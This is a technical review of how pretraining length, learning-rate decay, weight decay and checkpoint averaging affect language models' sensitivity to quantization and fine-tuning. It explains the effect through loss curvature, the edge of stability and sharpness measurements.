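|---|---|
| Context extension (training on longer texts) | Fell |
| Mid-training (general reasoning data) | Rose sharply |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fell |
| Preference training | Fell |
| Averaging preference-trained and mid-training weights | Fell below the error of both |

The first four stages all added tokens, yet the error fell in three of them. Total token count therefore cannot predict how well a finished model will quantize. The stages also differed in data and training settings, and these measurements do not show which of these differences mattered.

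### One small model, stopped at different points

To hold everything else constant, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text, using a warmup-stable-decay schedule. They also copied the model at five earlier points, from 12 to 82 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in each copy. The type of data stayed the same throughout, unlike in OLMo 2.

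The error increased slightly during the constant phase and jumped each time the learning rate fell. The finished models all had similar errors. Under the formula from Kumar and colleagues, going from 12 to 100 billion tokens should have nearly tripled the error. The ratios in this test, about 75 to 625 tokens per parameter, are within the range their experiments covered, so extrapolation cannot explain the mismatch. The pattern was similar with AWQ and LLM.int8(), another quantization method.

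The group then repeated part of the earlier study, training models with 70 and 160 million parameters on different numbers of tokens, once with a cosine schedule and once with a constant learning rate followed by a short decay. With the cosine schedule, the error grew noticeably with the token count, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With the other schedule, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one, and the unquantized loss could be lower too.

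The number of tokens alone did not determine how fast the error grew. The exponent of 0.51 that Kumar and colleagues fitted probably describes models trained on a cosine schedule, and may be too high for models trained with a short decay.

### Peak learning rate and weight decay

The peak learning rate matters as well as the shape of the schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained the 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at four peak rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. Each increase in the peak lowered the quantization error. The runs at 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar losses before quantization, so the higher rate improved the quantized model without apparent harm to the unquantized one.

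Higher learning rates also gave lower errors in a much larger model, OLMo 2 7B, though its errors were smaller overall. This test compared versions trained at four learning rates for 250 billion tokens, with the rate then decayed over another 50 billion.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, using a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens. Each increase in the peak learning rate reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization, up to the highest rate they tried, 0.003. That was ten times the rate that gave the best base model. Similarly, decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but decaying it over the last 10% gave a better 4-bit model.

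The learning rate at the end of training does not fully explain quantization error. In one comparison by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, a cosine run with a much higher peak learning rate finished with lower loss and lower quantization error than runs with a short decay. At 3 bits, however, the loss of quantized models from cosine runs rose sharply near the end of training, which the group attributes to the very small learning rates in the last steps.

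They also varied weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Among models with similar losses before quantization, those with more weight decay had lower quantization errors. Weight decay had a smaller effect than the learning rate.

### Averaging weights instead of lowering the rate

Developers lower the learning rate because training at a high rate leaves random noise in the weights. Averaging several checkpoints also removes noise, without a decay phase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues noticed that each of the final OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which is an average of several runs, had a lower quantization error than any of those runs.

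They tested the idea on a 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate. They saved its weights every 500 steps, or about 250 million tokens, and averaged the latest five copies. Before quantization, the averaged model was better than the latest copy but worse than models whose learning rate had decayed. After 3-bit quantization, it had a lower loss than all of the decayed models. Averaging the published checkpoints of OLMo-1B also improved that model before and after 4-bit quantization.

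*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines when averaging helps. It describes a trade-off in which including older checkpoints removes more noise but also discards some recent progress. The table applies the paper's formulas to ten checkpoints saved 500 steps apart, the setup used in its experiments.

| Method | Average age of the weights | Noise variance remaining |
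|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint only | 0 steps | 100% |
| More weight on recent checkpoints (linear) | 1,500 steps | 12.7% |
| Equal weight on all ten | 2,250 steps | 10% |

In their analysis, the error from rounding is proportional to 1/(2^b − 1)², where b is the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes this factor 25 times larger, so removing noise becomes more important than keeping recent progress. Their experiments with a 125-million-parameter model were consistent with this: weighting checkpoints equally worked better at 2 bits, and favouring recent ones worked better at 4. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, averaging checkpoints gave lower mean perplexity across 2-, 3- and 4-bit quantization than either of two learning-rate decay schedules, with the largest advantage at 2 bits.

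Another test found much less benefit from averaging. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that averaging the last few checkpoints of a 500-million-parameter model reduced the loss added by quantization by up to 10% with simple rounding and up to 2% with GPTQ. Averaging made no discernible difference when the developers trained the low-precision model to imitate the original, so they left it out of their final method. They averaged checkpoints from the decay phase, whereas Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged checkpoints from the constant phase in their controlled test. That may explain the smaller gain, since averaging during the decay cannot avoid any damage the decay has already done.

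### How the loss curves around the weights

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantization changed the weights less in models trained at lower peak learning rates, yet raised their loss more. The extra damage therefore came from their loss rising more steeply as the weights changed, not from larger rounding errors.

They then measured the curvature of the loss, using its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the sharpness, gives the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, reflects curvature in every direction. If rounding moved each weight by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance σ², the expected rise in loss near a minimum would be about

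½ · σ² · trace(H).

Rounding affects almost every weight, so the trace should predict quantization error better than the sharpness does. The formula is only approximate for GPTQ, which adjusts some weights to compensate for errors in others.

In the 160-million-parameter model, the trace stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, closely following the quantization error. The sharpness also jumped during the decay, but it had already risen once early in the constant phase, when only the largest eigenvalue grew and the others stayed low. During the decay, all 25 eigenvalues that the group tracked increased. Higher peak learning rates produced a lower trace and lower sharpness, and averaging checkpoints also led to flatter regions of the loss.

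This evidence is correlational, and the group presents the link between decay, curvature and quantization error as a hypothesis. They did rule out one alternative explanation, that the error comes from the growth in gradients at the end of these training runs. When they used AdamC, a variant of the standard AdamW optimizer that reduces this growth, the quantization error was almost identical. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) reach a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, and cite the quantization results as consistent with theirs.

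### Does the token count matter in longer runs?

The results of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues do not rule out an effect of token count. Error still rose slightly while the learning rate was constant, and in the 70-million-parameter model it grew with the token count even when the decay was short. They saw no such growth in the 160-million-parameter model, but that model has less than half as many tokens per parameter at the same token count, and their longest run with it reached only 625 tokens per parameter.

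Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens, or 200 to 3,200 tokens per parameter. At 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantization raised the loss by 0.14, and the damage was much greater at the highest token counts. Those runs used a cosine schedule, so the group repeated the comparison with a constant learning rate followed by a decay over the last 10% of training. With standard training, sensitivity to quantization was again greatest at the highest token counts. Every run in this second set used the same schedule shape, so a change in shape cannot explain the increase in sensitivity.

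*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence. It compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that changes a weight matrix by the same amount in every direction. The models were trained on 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter, all with a constant learning rate followed by a decay to zero. The researchers then added random noise to each weight matrix in proportion to its size, rather than quantizing the models. This keeps the relative size of the change fixed, so any difference in damage comes from the model's sensitivity.

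The noise damaged the models trained with Muon more than those trained with AdamW at every token count, and the gap widened as token count grew. So sensitivity to noise can depend on token count when the type of schedule is fixed. But a comparison of the two optimizers does not show how fast sensitivity grows with AdamW alone. Li and colleagues chose the best peak learning rate separately for each token count. Between 80 and 2,560 tokens per parameter, the best rate for the 60-million-parameter model hardly changed with AdamW but fell from 0.014 to 0.005 with Muon. Part of the widening gap could therefore come from Muon's lower learning rate.

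| Study | Model | Schedule | Tokens per parameter | Damage as tokens increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 30 million | Cosine | 50–870 | Grows |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | 160 million | Constant, then decay | 75–625 | About the same |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | SmolLM3, 3 billion | Constant phase only | Up to 3,300 | Nearly flat after an early rise |
| Watts and colleagues | 60 million | Cosine; constant, then decay | 200–3,200 | Grows |
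| Li and colleagues (noise) | 60 million | Constant, then decay | 5–2,560 | Grows for Muon relative to AdamW |

The ratios are only roughly comparable because papers count parameters differently. Kumar and colleagues, for example, leave out the table that converts tokens to vectors, which makes up a large share of a very small model. By their method, the ratio of 625 would be considerably higher.

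These results could be consistent if, with a short decay, token count begins to matter only at high ratios, perhaps above 1,000 tokens per parameter. This is an inference, since none of the studies tested for such a threshold. SmolLM3's error barely changed up to about 3,300 tokens per parameter, but those measurements were taken before the learning rate fell, so they don't rule out a threshold. The damage might have been smaller if Hugging Face had started the decay after 1 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, but this can't be tested with the published checkpoints.

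The peak learning rate could also explain the disagreement. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used 0.003 in their main test of token count. In the cosine runs by Watts and colleagues, 0.0003 gave the best base model. A higher rate reduces quantization error, so it might delay or hide the effect of extra tokens. The two groups also used different data, model sizes and final learning rates.

The later evidence for a token effect is not fully independent of the original claim, because Aditi Raghunathan co-authored *Scaling Laws for Precision* as well as the papers by Watts and colleagues and Li and colleagues. A direct test of the token effect would train one small model at a fixed peak learning rate, lower the rate to zero at several points between a few hundred and several thousand tokens per parameter, and repeat the series at a second peak rate.

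## Does fine-tuning do more damage to models trained for longer?

Fine-tuning does more damage to small models that were pre-trained for longer, and past a certain number of tokens the damage can outweigh the gains from the extra pre-training. Springer and colleagues named this effect catastrophic overtraining in a paper posted in March 2025 and presented at ICML later that year. They found it in a public model with about one billion parameters and in much smaller models they trained themselves, but not in a 7-billion-parameter model. Later studies also found that longer-trained models forget more, though one attributes the increase mainly to the decay of the pre-training learning rate.

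### Fine-tuning the OLMo-1B checkpoints

Springer and colleagues started from six public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, trained on between 0.04 and 3.1 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on three kinds of data:

- Anthropic-HH contains 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The group trained only on the preferred responses.
- TULU is a mixture of instruction datasets, from which the group took 200,000 random examples.
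- LLaVA teaches a language model to answer questions about images. It first trains an adapter that connects the language model to a vision model, and then trains the whole model.

The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint at several learning rates (seven for the instruction datasets) and kept the model that did best on the fine-tuning task. For instruction tuning, that was the model with the best score on AlpacaEval, in which a stronger model judges how often the answers beat those of a reference model. They then measured general ability on standard benchmarks unrelated to following instructions.

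Before fine-tuning, the model improved with each checkpoint. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token one, so the second half of pre-training brought no net gain in performance after fine-tuning. The group reports a similar reversal after fine-tuning on TULU.

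In the LLaVA experiments, the model's score on image questions kept improving with more pre-training, but fine-tuning also took away more of its general ability. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the loss was large enough that the longer-trained model scored lower after fine-tuning than the model trained for less time.

OLMo-2-7B's performance after fine-tuning did not begin to fall with pretraining of up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B's performance began to fall at around 2,100. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 15 trillion tokens to reach the same point, so this result doesn't show that larger models avoid the decline.

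The OLMo-1B result rests on few measurements. Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs per checkpoint, but there is no checkpoint between 2.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens, and the fall is only a few percent. The checkpoints also come from a single training run, so the learning rate differs between them. On OLMo-1B's linear schedule, it was about a third of its peak at 2.4 trillion tokens and a tenth at the end. The group acknowledges this problem and ran a second set of experiments to address it.

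### Adding random noise

These experiments used models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, trained on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of web text. Each token count had its own training run, with a cosine schedule that reduced the learning rate to zero. The main results come from the 30-million-parameter models, which were trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

Fine-tuning changes weights in a direction that depends on the data. To start with something simpler, the group added random noise to every weight:

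θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the trained weights, and ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. Σ is the covariance of the model's randomly initialized weights, so layers with larger initial weights get more noise. γ sets the strength of the noise. Because Σ doesn't depend on training, a model trained on 4 billion tokens gets noise of the same size as one trained on 128 billion.

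At every noise level, the rise in perplexity on web text grew steadily with the number of pre-training tokens. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. If anything, perplexity understates the effect, because the same rise in loss produces a smaller rise in perplexity when the original perplexity is lower.

As the number of pre-training tokens increased, the perplexity of the noisy model first fell and then rose. It rose once the growing damage from the noise outweighed the shrinking gains in the base model, as happens past the critical token count for quantization. With stronger noise, the rise began at a lower token count.

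### Finding the turning point

An example with invented numbers shows how the U-shape arises. Suppose each doubling of the training tokens lowers the base model's loss by about 70% as much as the previous doubling did, while the damage from noise increases by 50%. For small amounts of noise, the damage is roughly proportional to the square of the noise strength γ, so doubling γ quadruples the damage.

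| Tokens | Base loss | Damage, weak noise | Loss, weak noise | Damage, double noise | Loss, double noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4.00 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.06 | 4.06 |
| 8 billion | 3.80 | 0.02 | 3.82 | 0.09 | 3.89 |
| 16 billion | 3.66 | 0.03 | 3.69 | 0.14 | 3.80 |
| 32 billion | 3.56 | 0.05 | 3.61 | 0.20 | 3.76 |
| 64 billion | 3.49 | 0.08 | 3.57 | 0.30 | 3.79 |
| 128 billion | 3.44 | 0.11 | 3.55 | 0.46 | 3.90 |

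With double noise, the best model is the one trained on 32 billion tokens. Doubling training to 64 billion lowers the base model's loss by 0.07 but adds 0.10 to the damage. With weak noise, the loss is still falling at 128 billion tokens, so a test that stopped there would show no reversal. The reversal would come at 256 billion, where the base model's loss would be about 0.035 lower but the damage about 0.06 greater.

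Sensitivity grows at the same rate in both cases, and only the size of the change to the weights differs. A study can therefore find no reversal even when sensitivity is growing, if the change was too small, or the training too short, for the damage to overtake the gains.

### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including math problems, Python code, questions about social situations and several classification tasks. They held the learning rate fixed across checkpoints so that each model's weights would change by a similar amount. When they measured the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning, it was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on how long the model had been pre-trained. The extra damage in longer-trained models therefore came from greater sensitivity to weight changes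 rather than from larger changes.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern as the noise experiments. At a fixed learning rate, it raised perplexity on web text more in models with more pre-training, and high rates produced the U-shaped curve. At some of these high rates, performance on the fine-tuning task also got worse with more pre-training. The group conjectures that progressive sensitivity is universal, but it tested only noise and fine-tuning, and left pruning and reinforcement learning to future work.

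### Why tuning the learning rate helps only sometimes

In practice, people choose the learning rate that works best for their task. This can cancel the effect if longer-trained models need smaller changes. For small changes, the damage is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the square of the learning rate, so if the sensitivity doubles, lowering the learning rate by 29% keeps the damage the same. Whether a developer can lower it that far depends on how well the model still learns the task.

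Springer and colleagues describe three possible outcomes as pre-training gets longer:

| Best fine-tuning learning rate | Fine-tuning task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Eventually gets worse | Eventually gets worse |
| Falls slowly | Improves | Eventually gets worse |
| Falls quickly | Improves | Improves |

They tested 27 learning rates, from 0.000004 to 0.006, and selected the best for each model and task. Tuning removed the reversal entirely for only one of the six tasks in their main results:

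| Dataset | Task | Worse on the task itself? | Worse on web text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Math problems | No | Yes |
| Starcoder-Python | Code | No | Yes |
| SIQA | Social reasoning | No | No |
| MR | Sentiment of film reviews | No | Yes |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | Yes | Yes |
| TREC | Types of question | Yes | No |

After fine-tuning on math, code or film reviews, models with more pre-training still did better on the task they had learned, but their general ability was worse. A developer could avoid some of that loss by using a lower learning rate than the best one for the task, though the model would then learn the task less well.

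A low learning rate may harm performance on the fine-tuning task less than it sounds. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about one billion parameters at a range of learning rates and compared them at points where they had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. The models trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability. But the comparison matched loss on the fine-tuning examples, not on new ones, so it does not show how much a low rate harms performance on the task.

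### A model that learns one feature at a time

Springer and colleagues also prove that a reversal can occur in a much simpler model, which multiplies its input by two matrices. Pre-training adjusts these matrices so that their product matches a target matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the target into *d* separate features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Earlier work by others had shown that, when training starts from very small weights, such a network learns the features one after another, strongest first, so it learns more of them with more pre-training.

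The loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the features still missing, so learning feature *n* lowers it by σₙ². Now add noise with variance γ² to every entry of both matrices. The network stores part of each learned feature in each matrix, and noise in one matrix is multiplied by what the other contains. On average, this adds 2dγ²σₙ to the loss for every learned feature. The net effect of learning feature *n* on the noisy model's loss is

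2dγ²σₙ − σₙ² = σₙ(2dγ² − σₙ).

This is negative when the feature's strength is above 2dγ² and positive when it is below. Suppose four features have strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1, and γ² is 0.375, so the threshold is 3.

| Feature strength | Loss removed by learning it | Loss added by noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 24 | −40 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |

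The noisy model performs best after learning two features, while the original keeps improving until it has learned all four. According to the theorem, if the noise is strong enough, there is a turning point after which every further feature makes the noisy model worse. There is no turning point if 2dγ² is smaller than the strength of the weakest feature, so the decline depends on the noise, although the paper calls it inevitable.

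A similar argument applies to fine-tuning, where the new task uses the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature to its new strength and leaves the features the model hasn't learned at zero. A feature that moves from σ to σ′ adds (σ′ − σ)² to the pre-training loss. This amount is never negative, so the damage accumulates as the model learns more features during pre-training, an effect called progressive sensitivity.

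A reversal also requires the damage to exceed σ², the amount by which learning the feature lowered the loss. This happens only if σ′ is more than twice σ. For instance, missing a feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the loss. If the model learns the feature and fine-tuning then raises its strength to 3, the error adds 4 to the loss, which is worse than if the model had never learned the feature.

The theorem for fine-tuning assumes that the new task depends much more strongly than pre-training did on every feature beyond some point. Under this assumption, the pre-training loss after fine-tuning rises with each further feature the model learns in pre-training. Penalizing movement away from the pre-trained weights delays the point where this loss starts to rise, but the model fits the new task less well.

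That assumption is hard to meet, because a fine-tuning dataset is usually narrow and probably makes little use of many of the weaker features a model has learned. In this theoretical model, a task that relies on a feature less than pre-training did cannot cause a reversal. The proof also assumes that both tasks share the same underlying features, but real tasks share only some of them.

The simple model is relevant to the dispute over learning rates because its sensitivity grows even though its pre-training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, with no schedule or decay. In principle, longer training alone can therefore cause a reversal, whether or not it is the main cause in language models.

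### The learning rate again

The small-model experiments only partly remove the learning-rate problem. Every run ended with a learning rate of zero, so the final rate did not vary with token count. But the longer runs still spent more tokens at low rates, as in the quantization experiments by Kumar and colleagues. The peak rate was also fairly low, at 0.0003. Watts and colleagues later found that higher peak rates reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on code, as well as damage from quantization.

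Rofin and colleagues, at a different university from the original group, repeated the fine-tuning experiment with Anthropic-HH on checkpoints from several public models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy on general benchmarks, in line with the original finding. In SmolLM3, however, the loss of accuracy jumped when the pre-training learning rate began to fall. They also measured how far fine-tuning rotated the model's internal representations away from those of the base model. This rotation stayed the same over trillions of tokens of pre-training at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply as the rate fell.

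Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the same pattern when they quantized SmolLM3. Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay, rather than the token count alone, drives catastrophic overtraining, but they say that their evidence is correlational. They measured the drop from the base model's score to the fine-tuned model's. With longer pretraining, that drop can grow even while the fine-tuned model is still getting better, so it is evidence that the model becomes more sensitive to fine-tuning rather than that it ends up worse afterward.

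Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of decay directly and at a larger scale. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several schedules, including one that kept the learning rate constant to the end. They then fine-tuned each model on instructions, using the best learning rate for each. The table compares the constant-rate models with the best model trained with decay, using scores averaged over several benchmarks.

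| Model | Pre-training tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 350 billion | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion parameters | 500 billion | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| 1 billion parameters | 2 trillion | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |

Models trained without learning-rate decay were worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards than models trained with it. Every comparison held the token count fixed, so decay alone can produce this kind of reversal. The gains of 0.3 to 1.1 points after fine-tuning are smaller than the 2 to 3% fall in OLMo-1B, whose learning rate dropped by two thirds between the two relevant checkpoints. The schedule may have caused part of that fall. But Yano and colleagues did not compare token counts under a fixed schedule, so their results cannot show whether the extra tokens also contributed.

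### Other tests of the effect

The reversal persists even when fine-tuning settings are chosen to minimise forgetting. Watts and colleagues ran more than 3,500 fine-tuning experiments on models with 20 to 150 million parameters. For each base model, they set a target loss on the new task and picked the run that reached it with the least forgetting. When 60-million-parameter models trained in the standard way were fine-tuned on code, math and music data, forgetting still overtook the gains from pre-training. In the model trained on 192 billion tokens, learning the code dataset raised the loss on web text by about 0.5, a 65% increase in perplexity. The replication is careful but not independent, since three of its five authors also worked on the original paper. Its main runs also used a cosine schedule.

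The degradation from overtraining also depends on how the new data is introduced. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares the usual abrupt switch to instruction data with two alternatives. One moves gradually from the pre-training loss to the instruction loss, and the other mixes some pre-training text into the fine-tuning data throughout. When the learning rate was chosen for the new task, both methods reduced the degradation. A reversal measured with ordinary fine-tuning may therefore be smaller for developers who mix in pre-training data, which is increasingly common.

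Overtrained models also seem to gain less from further pre-training. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports diminishing benefits when developers start a second stage of pre-training from such a model, along with larger gradients during that stage. This concerns how much a model can still learn, not how much it forgets.

None of this means that developers should go back to 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, compared models with 5 to 901 million parameters that could make several attempts at each question. They fixed the compute for both training and answering, so smaller models got more training tokens and more attempts. These are the shares of questions that the models answered correctly at least once, after fine-tuning on each test's training set:

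| Test | Best overtrained model | Best compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 66.8% (84 million parameters) | 57.6% (347 million) |
| ARC-Easy | 8.2% (37 million) | 3.4% (455 million) |
| OpenBookQA | 2.6% (37 million) | 0.4% (901 million) |

At this budget, the 37-million-parameter model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. Part of its advantage comes from having about 27 attempts per question, compared with one or two for the larger models. The study measured only the tasks it fine-tuned on, so its results don't reflect any loss of other abilities in the small models. Fine-tuning somewhat lowered the best number of tokens per parameter, though that number remained well above 20. Roberts and colleagues link this drop to the findings on OLMo-1B.

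## Why does sensitivity grow during pre-training, and can it be prevented?

As pre-training goes on, the loss around a model's weights becomes more sharply curved, so the same change to the weights does more damage. Much of this increase in curvature happens when the learning rate falls. Researchers have reduced it by training at higher learning rates, by shortening or skipping the decay, and by using optimizers designed to find flatter regions, though these methods often make the base model slightly worse. The largest models in these tests had 8 billion parameters.

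### Curvature and distance

If someone changes a model's weights from θ to θ + Δ, a second-order Taylor expansion estimates the new loss from the slope and curvature at θ:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H has one entry for each pair of weights, which gives how fast the slope for one changes as the other moves. After a long training run the gradient is small, so Watts and colleagues drop the middle term. The rise in loss is then about

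½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature in the direction they move. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage, while doubling the curvature only doubles it.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its loss has a curvature of 20 along the first and 1 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 20 = 0.1. Moving the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is 20, and the trace is 21.

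The trace matters most for rounding and random noise, which spread over all directions. Fine-tuning instead moves the weights in one particular direction, where the curvature cannot exceed the sharpness but may be far lower.

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to compute in full. Researchers instead estimate its trace or largest eigenvalue, or they add a little noise to the weights and measure how much the output changes.

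### The edge of stability

The learning rate limits the sharpness because an optimizer cannot settle in a valley that is too narrow for its steps. In the two-weight example, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the first weight's distance from its best value by 1 − 20η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so each step overshoots the best value but ends closer to it. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, so each step ends further away. In general, gradient descent is stable only while the sharpness is below 2/η.

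Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that neural networks train at this limit. They trained small networks, mostly image classifiers, and computed each gradient on the full training set. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η, a rise they call progressive sharpening. It then hovered at or just above that value for most of the remaining training. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the loss jumped up and down but kept falling over longer periods.

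Two of their experiments show that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. In one, they trained a network until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the learning rate by a third. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300. In the other, they trained an image classifier with steps so small that the limit never applied, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228.

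If a developer lowers the learning rate tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, the limit on sharpness rises from 200 to 2,000. If the sharpness reaches the new limit, a fixed change to the weights in the steepest direction does ten times as much damage, and a change 3.2 times smaller does as much damage as before. If curvature rose tenfold in every direction, the developer would need about 1.7 extra bits per weight to keep the damage from quantization the same, because each extra bit halves the rounding error and so quarters the damage.

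With a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the limit on sharpness doubles by halfway through the schedule and reaches about 40 times its original value by 90%. But sharpness takes time to rise, which may be why a short decay leaves a model less sensitive than a long one.

The rule explains why sensitivity would stay flat while the learning rate is constant and jump when the learning rate falls, but not why sharpness rises in the first place. Cohen and colleagues did not know why, though they found that sharpness rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks.

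### Why the rule is looser for Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Both divide each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. The stability limit then applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the sharpness after rescaling each weight by its divisor.

For Adam with its usual momentum setting of 0.9, the limit is 38/η. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that the preconditioned sharpness settles at this value when each gradient uses the full training set. But the ordinary sharpness kept rising. When training became unstable, the gradients grew, which raised the divisors and shrank the steps. This brought the preconditioned sharpness back below the limit, so the optimizer could continue into a sharper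 region.

This happened mainly at low learning rates. At high rates, the instability more often moved the weights into a flatter region. When the group trained an image classifier to the same loss at several rates, lower rates gave sharper solutions, as they do with plain gradient descent. Smaller batches kept the preconditioned sharpness below the limit for much of training. For a language model, 38/η is therefore closer to an upper bound on the preconditioned sharpness than a prediction of its value.

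Rounding and noise act directly on the weights, so the damage they do depends on the ordinary curvature, which Adam doesn't cap. In principle, then, sensitivity can grow with the number of tokens even at a constant learning rate. This would fit the slight rise in quantization error that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw before the decay, though nobody has shown that it is the cause.

### Measurements in language models

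*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models also become sharper. Its measure, critical sharpness, is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. Computing it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, so it works on models too large for the usual methods.

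In OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose continuously through 4 trillion tokens of pre-training and 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The learning rate fell throughout this period, so the rise could be due to the falling learning rate, the additional tokens, or both. In small models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, preconditioned sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose when the learning rate fell.

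Rofin and colleagues used a different measure on checkpoints from five public models. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight and recorded how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In a model with 14 million parameters, which was small enough for them to compute the true sharpness, this measure rose and fell with it. The estimated sharpness grew over pre-training in all five models. In SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, which were both trained with a constant learning rate for a long phase, the estimate stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply.

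These are observations of finished training runs. Yano and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, training models on the same data with different schedules. In their model with 1 billion parameters, the trace of the Hessian was two to three times higher after training with decay than without it. Across the seven schedules they compared at this size, models with a higher trace tended to do worse after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71. With so few schedules, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

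Rofin and colleagues also directly tested their hypothesis that learning-rate decay increases sharpness, but the result went against it. They took a SmolLM3 checkpoint from the constant-learning-rate phase and trained it for another 2,000 steps, about 4 billion tokens, in each of two runs. The learning rate stayed constant in one run and fell to zero over the second half of the other. The estimated sharpness was similar in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different dataset disturbed it. Hugging Face's decay in the original SmolLM3 training covered about a trillion tokens, compared with 2 billion in this test, so the result is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

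### Does sharpness depend on how the weights are scaled?

A long-standing objection is that sharpness is not very informative about a network because it depends on how the weights are scaled. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that for many common networks one can build another with exactly the same outputs and an arbitrarily sharper minimum. They were disputing the idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data.

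For example, suppose a network has two weights. It multiplies its input by the first, sets any negative result to zero, and multiplies by the second. The input is 1, the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every output the same.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 1 | 10 |
| Second weight | 1 | 0.1 |
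| Sharpness | 4 | 200 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to the second weight | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Loss after raising the second weight by 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

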